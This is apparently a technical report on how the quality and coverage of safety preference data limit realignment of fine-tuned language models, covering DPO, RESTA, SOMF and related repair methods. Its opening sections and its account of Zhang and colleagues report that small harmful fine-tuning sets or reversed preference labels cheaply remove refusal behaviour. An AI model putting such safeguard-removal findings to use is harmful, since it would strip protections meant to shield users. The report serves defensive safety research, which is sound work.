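# How the quality and coverage of safety preference data limit safety realignment

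## Safety realignment and the preference pair

Safety realignment restores safe behaviour to a language model whose safety training has weakened, usually because someone later fine-tuned the model for another purpose. "Safe" here mostly means that the model declines requests for help with crime, violence, fraud and similar harms, or answers them without giving that help. Many realignment methods train the model on safety preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt and two responses, one labelled safer than the other. What the model learns therefore depends on the labels, how the two responses differ and which prompts the pairs cover.

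### How a chat model gains and loses its safety training

A chat model begins as a network trained to predict the next piece of text. This pre-training gives it broad knowledge, including harmful knowledge, but the model does not reliably follow instructions and does not tend to refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Usually they add a stage that learns from comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, a separate reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce answers that score highly. Developers include harmful requests in these stages, with refusals as the desired answers.

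When customers fine-tune a safety-trained model for their own work, it can lose much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers with no harmful intent. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on deliberately harmful data was cheaper and did more damage, with ten examples, at a cost below $0.20, raising the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%.

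The fine-tuning method matters as much as the data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca examples. When training could change every weight, just 100 examples raised the share of harmful test requests the model answered from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

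Fine-tuning on harmless tasks often makes models less safe, but not always. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models tuned on such tasks and found that one of them, a Qwen model with a poor initial safety record, became safer. Training on school maths problems cut its harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%. The training text itself seems to cause much of the damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Llama model's harmfulness rose far less when it was fine-tuned on its own answers to the Alpaca questions than on the dataset's answers.

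Guo and colleagues traced the signals for refusing and complying through the layers of a damaged model and found that the refusal signal was still there, but the compliance signal overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one at the first word of the answer recovered 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusing. Starting the answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the share of harmful requests answered from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. If this account holds beyond the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the study, a model has less to learn during realignment than it did during its original safety training. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%, which counts against any general claim that realignment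 needs a large dataset.

### What realignment tries to restore

In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) aim to restore the safety of the originally aligned model without losing the skill added by later fine-tuning, which further safety training can overwrite. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also use "realignment" for a more severe case, in which a company wants to repair a published model before use after an attacker has deliberately removed its safeguards. This report uses the term for both cases, but a method that repairs accidental damage may not repair sabotage.

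Preference pairs are one of several ways to realign a fine-tuned model for safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to copy the direction associated with refusal from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned model, without any training. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and runs a small classifier beside it that diverts harmful prompts to a refusal. Yi and colleagues merge the weights of two models, but they still use preference pairs to learn which weights to merge.

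### One pair, and what DPO does with it

Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note to excuse a day off work, and the model gives two responses. In the first, it declines to forge a note and offers to draft an honest request for leave. In the second, it writes the note, with an invented clinic and signature. An annotator marks the first as safer, so it becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one.

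A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is preferred. If the rejected response is a forged note, the pair doesn't record how bad the note is or whether the chosen response is good enough. Two forged notes, one less convincing than the other, would make an equally valid pair.

The commonest way to train on such records is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a replacement for the reward model and reinforcement learning of RLHF. They start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between two hidden scores, or rewards. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest reward while staying close to a frozen starting copy, the reference model. That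 problem has a known solution, in which the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ equals

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities the two models give to the two texts. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the implicit reward, the score that the model's own probabilities assign to a response. The loss is then

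$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset of pairs $D$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the positive constant $\beta$ sets the balance between earning reward and staying near the reference model; a larger $\beta$ penalises drift more heavily.

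The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front sets how hard. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair against the label, and close to 0 once they agree with it by a wide margin.

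The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta=0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the honest reply by 5 and that of the forged note by 25, the gap becomes $0.1\times(25-5)=2$ and the loss drops to about 0.13, even though the honest reply is now roughly 150 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other responses, and the pair contains no information about whether those are safe.

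The preference model itself has no absolute standard. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that training would ideally reach. The label fits equally well whether both doctor's notes are scored as harmless or both as dangerous, as long as the gap between their scores is the same. DPO can therefore teach a model which response is safer without teaching it whether either one is safe.

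Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data uses only the chosen responses. Its loss, $-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]$, trains the model to reproduce the chosen response token by token, so SFT has a fixed target, whatever the quality of that response. Given the pair of two forged notes, an SFT model learns to write the clumsier forgery and a DPO model learns to favour it over the better one, but neither learns to decline.

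Zhang and colleagues compared SFT methods, which they gave a question with its safe answer, with preference methods, which they gave the question with both the safe and unsafe answers. DPO restored the most safety in most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it also reduced general ability the most. They had first damaged models by training on pairs with the unsafe response marked as chosen, so the same algorithm can restore or damage safety depending on which response is marked as chosen.

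### Are the labels right, and do the pairs resemble use?

A set of pairs can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the response labelled safer may not be the safer one. A reversed label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the gradient, so the step moves the model toward the forged note. The step is stronger if the model already ranks the pair correctly, because the weighting factor then counts that ranking as a large error.

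The other is representativeness, meaning whether the prompts and responses resemble what the model will encounter in use. Ten thousand flawless pairs about forged documents contain no direct evidence about self-harm, or about requests in Hindi. More careful labelling would not fill that gap, and adding more topics would not correct a reversed label.

Experiments can easily confuse the effect of coverage with that of other dataset properties. Zhang and colleagues found that one public preference dataset realigned models better than another, and they credit its wider range of harm categories and its larger size. Because the datasets differed in both respects and came from different labelling projects, the result cannot isolate the effect of coverage. A second observation is more informative. After realignment, the harm categories in which models were strong or weak varied more with the dataset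 than with the base model or the training method.

Representative safety data, in the sense used here, resembles the requests a model will face. Resemblance to the data that will later retrain the model is a different property, and it can make safety training less durable. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares safety training sets that were close to a later fine-tuning task with sets that were far from it, as measured by the similarity of the model's internal representations. In one comparison, with 5,000 safety examples and some safety data mixed into the later Alpaca training, the rate of harmful answers reached 27.7% for the close set and 17.3% for the distant one. The results were not entirely consistent, since with 1,000 examples and no such mixing, a random selection did worse than either. The experiment also used supervised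 examples rather than preference pairs.

### How studies measure safety

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A second language model, the judge, normally decides which answers count. A harmful response rate is based on the content of the answer instead, since a model can respond to a dangerous question without giving dangerous help. *HyperSafe* reports that this rate fell from 19–31% to below 1%. Many papers use the two names loosely, so the judge's instructions are a better guide to what was measured than the name of the metric.

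To measure a pairwise preference rate, Yi and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 Turbo two answers to each question, one from the model under test and one from a base model without safety alignment, and asked which was better or whether they tied. Their aligned model scored 76.2% on one set of harmful questions and 52.8% on another. After fine-tuning on maths, it scored −19.6% on the second set. A negative score is possible only if losses to the base model count against wins. Like the training label, this score is relative, so a harmful answer can still win against another harmful answer.

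Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. On the same benchmark of harmful requests, Qi and colleagues report 16.1% harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and Guo and colleagues report 75.4%. But the two studies used different models, learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. Qi and colleagues also counted only answers with the worst of five scores, while Guo and colleagues counted every answer that their judge labeled unsafe. The difference in results therefore does not show that newer models are more fragile.

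Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when such comparisons hold: the rates must estimate the same quantity, and must estimate it validly. The number of attempts alone can break the first condition. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 98%. For the second condition they write the expected rate as

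$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true share of successful attacks, TPR the share of true successes that the judge flags and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems are equally unsafe, with $\alpha=0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One scores 0.46 and the other 0.60, purely because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each.

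Such errors are not rare. *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they often did little better than chance. That study tested a harder case than plain harmful questions, because it used prompts built to defeat safeguards and examined only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged. Harmfulness scores also vary with randomness in training. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run with different random seeds and got scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

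Comparing a model before and after realignment within one study, with the same questions, judge and sampling settings, avoids most of these problems, but fine-tuning can still change how often the judge errs. For example, Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions until it answered even dangerous requests with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged many of those letters as unsafe.

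## Where preference data enters each realignment method

Some realignment methods train the damaged model further, while others edit its weights directly. They use safety data differently, so the same flaw in the data causes different problems. The entries in the last column of the table follow from how the methods work, but few papers have tested them.

| Method | Safety data | What the data determines | What flawed data would damage |
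|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference fine-tuning | Preference pairs | The new weights | Safety, and skills from earlier fine-tuning |
| Adding a safety vector | Harmful questions with unsafe answers | The direction of one fixed change to the weights | Repair of harms missing from the answers |
| Learning a mask | Preference pairs | Which fine-tuning changes to keep | The choice between safe and task-specific weights |
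| Pruning or resetting weights | A calibration set, usually harmful questions with answers | Which weights to remove or restore | Task skill, if the wrong weights go |

### Direct preference fine-tuning

The simplest repair is to continue training the damaged model on safety preference pairs, usually with DPO. The pairs supply the whole training signal, so a reversed label trains the model toward the unsafe response. The pairs also don't measure the skill that the earlier fine-tuning added, because DPO compares the model with its reference only on the responses they contain. If those responses include no code, the loss doesn't reflect a decline in coding ability.

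Yi and colleagues measured this loss of task performance on a 7-billion-parameter model they had first aligned for safety. Fine-tuning on code raised its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 1.2% to 12.8%. DPO on safety pairs then cut the score to 2.7%. On a second copy fine-tuned on maths, DPO cut the score on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 10.3% to 4.6%, below the 8.7% it scored before maths training. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits how far weights move during the downstream fine-tuning, kept the coding score at 10.0% but left the model less safe than DPO did.

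### Adding a safety vector

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so the difference between two models' weights can be added to a third model. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) uses this arithmetic in RESTA, a method that adds a "safety vector" to a fine-tuned model without training that model again.

The obvious vector is the difference between a model after safety training and the same model before it. But that training usually teaches helpfulness as well, and the difference would contain both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead took the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and deliberately damaged a copy. They first collected answers to CATQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, from a model whose safety had weakened through fine-tuning on Alpaca. From the answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe they sampled 100, spread across the categories,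 and trained the copy to give them. The vector and the repair are then

$$\delta_{\text{safe}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}},\qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}},$$

where each $\theta$ is a full set of weights and $\gamma$, set to 0.5, controls the size of the addition.

RESTA therefore uses only the unsafe half of a preference pair. The argument for it assumes that fine-tuning moved the model some distance $\lambda$ in the direction opposite to $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. Adding the vector, scaled by $\gamma$, leaves a remainder of $(\lambda-\gamma)$ in that direction, so the repair is complete if $\gamma = \lambda$ and the direction is right. The direction depends on the 100 answers. If they represent some harms poorly, the vector may not point toward repairing those harms, and a larger $\gamma$ won't fix that. Any refusals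 among the answers would weaken the vector, because the damaged copy would learn to refuse and differ less from the original.

After LoRA fine-tuning on five tasks, models gave unsafe answers to 33.6% of CATQA questions on average. RESTA reduced this to 13.2%, compared with 2.2% for the original model. RESTA's vector came from CATQA questions, so the result on HarmfulQA, a separate set of questions on other topics, is better evidence that the repair generalises. There the rate fell from 18.2% to 5.9%, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The vector also helped in languages absent from the unsafe answers, though less completely. The rate fell from 53.6% to 27.4% on a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, compared with 10.2% for the original model, and from 55.1% to 37.8% on a Chinese one, compared with 15.3%.

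Yi and colleagues object that a safety vector's effectiveness is limited by the quality and representativeness of the unsafe data used to build it. The objection is plausible, but the RESTA experiments cannot settle it, because Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same unsafe answers throughout. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing it by building one vector from 1,000 harmful question–answer pairs in BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe, and another from a fresh sample of 1,000. Their own repair method beat RESTA with either vector, and they concluded that the choice of vector does not affect the method's effectiveness. However, both samples came from the same dataset, so they shared its labelling rules and range of harms. The result shows that the method works with a different random sample, but not what happens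 when an error or a gap runs through the whole dataset.

### Learning which changes to keep

Yi and colleagues designed subspace-oriented model fusion (SOMF) to restore safety without the loss of skill that direct fine-tuning causes. They trained their aligned starting model with DPO on about 50,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset. They removed every pair whose responses were both safe or both unsafe, which excludes cases like the two forged doctor's notes. They then fine-tuned copies of this model on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on code and on maths.

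The repair begins by subtracting the aligned weights from the fine-tuned ones. The result, $\delta=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{aligned}}$, is the task vector, and it contains everything the fine-tuning changed, whether useful or harmful. SOMF then multiplies each entry of the task vector by an entry of a mask $M$ and adds the product back to the aligned model:

$$\theta(W)=\theta_{\text{aligned}}+\lambda\,\big(\delta\odot M(W)\big).$$

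Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\lambda$ is a merging weight, and $W$ is the set of trainable numbers that determine the mask. When $\lambda=1$, a mask entry of 0 returns a weight to its aligned value, and an entry of 1 keeps the fine-tuned value.

Choosing between 0 and 1 is a jump, and gradient training needs smooth quantities. SOMF therefore gives every entry a trainable number $w_i$ and computes a soft version of the choice, which simplifies to

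$$\tilde m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i+\log\frac{u}{1-u}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a temperature. A high $w_i$ makes a value near 1 likely, and a low temperature pushes values toward the two ends. At each training step, SOMF builds the merged model with the current mask, computes the DPO loss on safety pairs and adjusts only $W$. The aligned weights and the task vector stay fixed.

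Preference pairs thus have a narrower influence here than in direct fine-tuning. A reversed label can make the mask keep a harmful change or discard a harmless one, but with a binary mask and $\lambda=1$, every weight still has either its aligned or its fine-tuned value. This limits the damage but doesn't rule it out, because a mixture of the two models can behave differently from both.

The paper describes its binary and continuous masks inconsistently. Its equations use SOMF_b for the binary mask and SOMF_c for the continuous one, but a sentence in the experimental section swaps the labels. Later analyses describe SOMF_c as continuous, so the equations' labels are probably right. The equation for the binary mask also sets values above 0.5 to 0, while the sentence introducing it sets them to 1.

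The safety scores are pairwise preference rates against the unaligned base model, calculated as

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}},$$

which the paper multiplies by 100. It runs from −100, if the tested model loses every comparison, to 100, if it wins them all. Without ties, a score of 77.1 would mean winning about 89% of comparisons. The averages over the five LoRA fine-tuning tasks were:

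| Model | CATQA | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, before fine-tuning | 76.15 | 52.78 |
| After fine-tuning | 37.19 | 8.41 |
| Repaired with RESTA | 52.14 | 9.13 |
| Repaired with SOMF_c | 70.10 | 28.31 |
| Repaired with SOMF_b | 77.10 | 33.68 |

On CATQA, SOMF_b recovered all the safety lost in fine-tuning. Its lead over the aligned model means little, because the test had only 110 questions and one changed verdict moves a model's score by 0.9 to 1.8 points. On BeaverTails, SOMF_b recovered 57% of the loss, and the maths model remained the weakest, at 11.51.

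Direct safety fine-tuning often restored more safety than SOMF in a comparison that used SOMF_c. On BeaverTails, direct fine-tuning scored 49.02 against SOMF_c's 33.09 for the code model, and 17.10 against 5.11 for the maths model. It also scored higher on CATQA for the maths model, but SOMF_c scored higher for the code model, by 78.90 to 75.89. SOMF_c preserved more coding skill, scoring 12.3% on HumanEval against 2.7% for direct fine-tuning. The better method therefore depends on how much task performance the user can accept losing.

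SOMF can also repair several fine-tuned models while merging them into one. Averaging the weights of four fine-tuned models gave a CATQA score of 38.53, and adding the SOMF_b mask raised it to 82.57. SOMF applies the same mask to all four task vectors here, so an error in the preference pairs would affect the repair of every task.

In their limitations section, Yi and colleagues write that the quality of the preference pairs limits their work, and that the data's accuracy and representativeness greatly influence how well the model understands safety concerns. They never tested this by varying the pairs. They describe the realignment pairs only as public data, distinct from the pairs used for the first alignment, and do not name the dataset. The weaker recovery on BeaverTails could mean that the pairs covered its harms poorly, but it could equally mean that the questions were harder or that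 the judge treated them differently. Only a run with other pairs could separate these explanations.

### Locating weights with a calibration set

Another family of methods runs a small calibration set through a model to measure which weights matter for safe or harmful behaviour, then removes or resets some of those weights. The set usually consists of harmful questions with one answer each, so these methods require a label for whether each answer is safe, not a comparison of which of two answers is safer.

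The repair method of Wu and colleagues, IRR, applies two tests to each change that fine-tuning made. The change must point against the safety vector, and the weight must matter for refusing. To measure the second property they take the aligned model's own refusals of harmful questions and calculate how sensitive the probability of those refusals is to each weight:

$$\hat F_\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y}\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x_i)\big)^2.$$

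Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ harmful questions and $y$ is a refusal. IRR undoes the changes that meet both conditions and adjusts the remaining ones to protect the task. On a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on school maths, it raised the average share of harmless answers from 80.1% to 99.6%, while the maths score fell slightly, from 43.1% to 42.9%.

When Wu and colleagues removed changes at random instead, they could still make the model safer, but task performance usually fell much more. Undoing enough of the fine-tuning restores the aligned model regardless of what the calibration set contains. A poor calibration set may therefore reduce performance on the fine-tuned task before it makes the repaired model less safe, and safety scores alone would not show that drop in performance.

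All such methods assume that weights important for safety are at least partly separate from those important for other tasks. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes this for linear subspaces, which are sets of directions in weight space. It examines what happens when later fine-tuning updates keep or lose their component in the main directions in which safety training changed a model. If safety and general ability share the same directions, even a perfectly labelled calibration set cannot isolate safety.

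Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) varied the calibration data in *Antidote*. Their method scores each weight of the fine-tuned model by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives, averaged over harmful questions with harmful answers, and by default sets the top 20% to zero. A Llama-2 model fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data gave harmful answers to 79.4% of test requests, and pruning reduced this to 64.6%.

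Changing the calibration data made little difference to the rate of harmful answers. Averaged over four mixtures, the rate was 67.35% with harmful examples, 68.03% with the user's own fine-tuning data, and 68.48% with only the benign part of that data. The paper calls the harmful set necessary, but each underlying score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points because it came from 1,000 test requests. The number of examples mattered slightly more. With no calibration data, the method just prunes the largest weights, and the rate was 72.1%. It was 70.6% with five examples, 69.3% with 1,000, and 69.4% with 5,000. These results don't show that calibration data is unimportant in general, because about two thirds of the answers were still harmful after the best of these repairs, and a method that repaired more might depend more on its data.

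In two later papers, a small calibration set was also enough. *LSSF* (2026) restores safety through a low-rank safety subspace, a small set of directions in the weights that it locates partly from calibration examples. On a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on Yahoo Answers, random samples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best result at 64 examples, and larger samples changed little. In *HyperSafe*, the number of calibration examples hardly affected safety, but task accuracy improved up to 50 examples.

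The kind of data can matter much more than the number of examples. Removing instruction-following data from *HyperSafe*'s training set raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%. Removing dialogue, maths and code, or question-answering data instead left the rate at 0.15% or lower. The instruction-following group was also the largest, at 6 of the 18 domains, so part of the effect may come from training on fewer domains.

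A later method from the team behind SOMF gives preference pairs a larger role. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, align a model on 2,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and then exaggerate the result to make a safer reference. If $W_0$ are the weights after supervised fine-tuning and $W_a$ the weights after preference training, the exaggerated weights are

$$W_e=(1+\beta)W_a-\beta W_0=W_0+(1+\beta)(W_a-W_0).$$

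The second form shows that NLSR multiplies the difference between the preference-trained and supervised weights by $1+\beta$. This also magnifies any contribution from mistaken preference pairs. NLSR then uses a set of safety examples to find the neurons most important for safety, and copies them from the exaggerated model into the layers where fine-tuning changed them most.

NLSR's results depended heavily on how it used its 2,000 examples. After fine-tuning on sentiment classification with 5% harmful data, a model first aligned by supervised fine-tuning gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time, and the repair reduced this only to 46.6%. The rate fell from 56.6% to 20.4% for a model aligned with DPO, and from 55.1% to 17.0% for one aligned with KTO, another preference method. The paper attributes the difference to weaker safety in the supervised model's neurons. The exaggeration step may also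 contribute, since its formula needs weights from both supervised and preference training. The experiment changed the training method but kept the same dataset, so it doesn't measure the effect of the pairs' quality.

### Replacing alignment data that nobody published

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely has the data that first made it safe, so it must find a substitute. This is true even of repairs that need very few examples, which in some experiments was just one. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, realigned their models with the public datasets hh-rlhf and safe-rlhf. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) tested how well such substitutes work when safety examples are mixed into the task data to preserve safety during fine-tuning, rather than used to repair it afterwards. The examples were single answers for supervised training, but realignment with preference data involves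 the same problem of finding a substitute.

They fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, with safety data making up 10% of the training examples. One substitute was BeaverTails, from which they kept only answers labelled safe, and another was AEGIS, a public safety dataset filtered in the same way. Only one of the models, OLMo 2, had published its original safety data. The average rates of harmful answers, in per cent, were:

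| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails, safe-labelled answers | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| AEGIS, safe-labelled answers | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| Original safety data | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Generated by the model itself | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

For three of the four models, adding supposedly safe answers from BeaverTails was far worse than adding no safety data. This is direct evidence that a poor substitute can do harm, but it does not show what was wrong with the answers. Fang and colleagues blame low-quality or noisy examples but did not test that explanation. Another possible factor is that the answers were not generated by the model being trained. In an experiment by Fraser and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning did more damage when the answers came from outside the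 model.

In their alternative, generative replay, the model produces its own safety data. For each of 38 areas of harm, the researchers told the aligned model that it had once refused a request in that area and asked it to repeat the request. They also supplied the start of the reply, so that the model continued with an invented request. They removed near-duplicates and irrelevant requests, then had the model answer the rest. A separate safety classifier, WildGuard, flagged unsafe answers, and the model replaced them after an explicit instruction to refuse.

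Fang and colleagues divide the gap between the original data and a generated substitute into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{xy},q_{xy})=\mathrm{KL}(p_x,q_x)+\sum_x p_x(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{y\mid x},q_{y\mid x}).$$

$\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. Here $p$ is the distribution of the original dataset, $q$ is that of the substitute, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its answer. The first term on the right compares the prompts, and the second compares the original answers with the model's answers, averaged over the original prompts. A substitute can therefore fail because its prompts cover the wrong things or because its answers are wrong, just as preference data can have problems with coverage or with labels.

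The researchers argue that the second term is small because alignment training taught the model to imitate the original answers. Their results support this for OLMo 2, where training on unedited generated data led to 0.55% harmful answers, about the same as the 0.60% with the original data. For Llama 3, the unedited data lowered the rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Dropping the requests that had received unsafe answers made no clear difference, giving a rate of 4.99%, while keeping those requests and replacing their answers with refusals gave 0.58%.

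That last comparison is the closest one here to an experiment on answer quality, since the model, task and training method stayed the same, but the mix of prompts also changed. Fang and colleagues drew up to half of the safety examples from requests that the model had first answered unsafely, and dropping those requests removed the hardest cases from training. The gain therefore combines the effects of correct answers and better coverage of the model's weak points. The researchers used WildGuard both to select the answers to replace and to judge the final models, so any kind of unsafe answer it fails to recognize would go uncorrected in the training data and undetected in the test.

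More safety data was not always better. When its share rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one set of adversarial requests rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after maths training. Closely matching the original data is also not always the right goal, because a close copy of a poorly chosen set would have the same weakness. Hsiung and colleagues found an advantage for safety sets that were unlike the later task, and it remained when they added other defences during fine-tuning.

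Someone repairing a damaged model could generate replacement data in the same way, but would need to use the original aligned model, since the damaged one may comply with the requests it generates. RESTA, SOMF and IRR already require a copy of the original model. If that model first answers a request unsafely, the answer and the refusal that replaces it would also form a preference pair, though Fang and colleagues trained only on the refusals.

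## What the labels in public safety datasets record

Researchers who lack a model's original alignment data often use the public datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. All three contain prompts, alternative responses and human judgements of those responses. But the annotators answered different questions, and a judgement that correctly answers one of those questions can be wrong when used as a safety label.

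### The questions annotators answered

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic built from two separate sets of conversations. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so training treats the other response as the preferred one. Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters.

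The researchers largely let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference. For the rest, they recorded which response the crowdworker chose, but not the category or severity of any harm, or whether either response was safe. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

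Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers about safety directly in *BeaverTails*. They took opening questions from existing collections of red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers, and had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer each one several times. Crowdworkers first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. An answer counted as safe only if it created no risk in any category, so a harmful question could still have a safe answer. Workers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

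The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety annotations of 99,734 distinct answers, and 55% of the annotations are "unsafe". Annotators agreed on the safe/unsafe label 81.7% of the time but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 50% for both. Because annotators had to rank a safe answer above an unsafe one, most of the disagreement about ranking probably concerns pairs with the same label. Annotators thus found it much easier to judge whether an answer was safe than to judge which of two safe, or two unsafe, answers was safer.

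Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) also had language models write most of the prompts for *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Alpaca3-70B wrote 63.6% of them and an uncensored model, WizardLM-30B, wrote another 14.0%. The researchers gave these models examples and rules for each of 19 harm categories and asked for questions at three levels of severity. Minor harm can be put right without outside help, moderate harm needs government or professional intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. To get two different answers to each prompt, the researchers generated ten alternatives to the first answer and chose the second from the three least similar to it.

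Annotators again gave each answer a safety label, now with a severity level. They ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also chose the better answer overall, taking both into account. GPT-4 proposed labels with reasons before the annotators decided and did the first quality check afterwards, so its 82.3% agreement with crowdworkers is not agreement between independent judges. Researchers agreed with crowdworkers 83.8% of the time. The paper doesn't report agreement on safety labels and rankings separately, so it is unclear whether rankings were the harder task here too.

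### The safer response may not be safe

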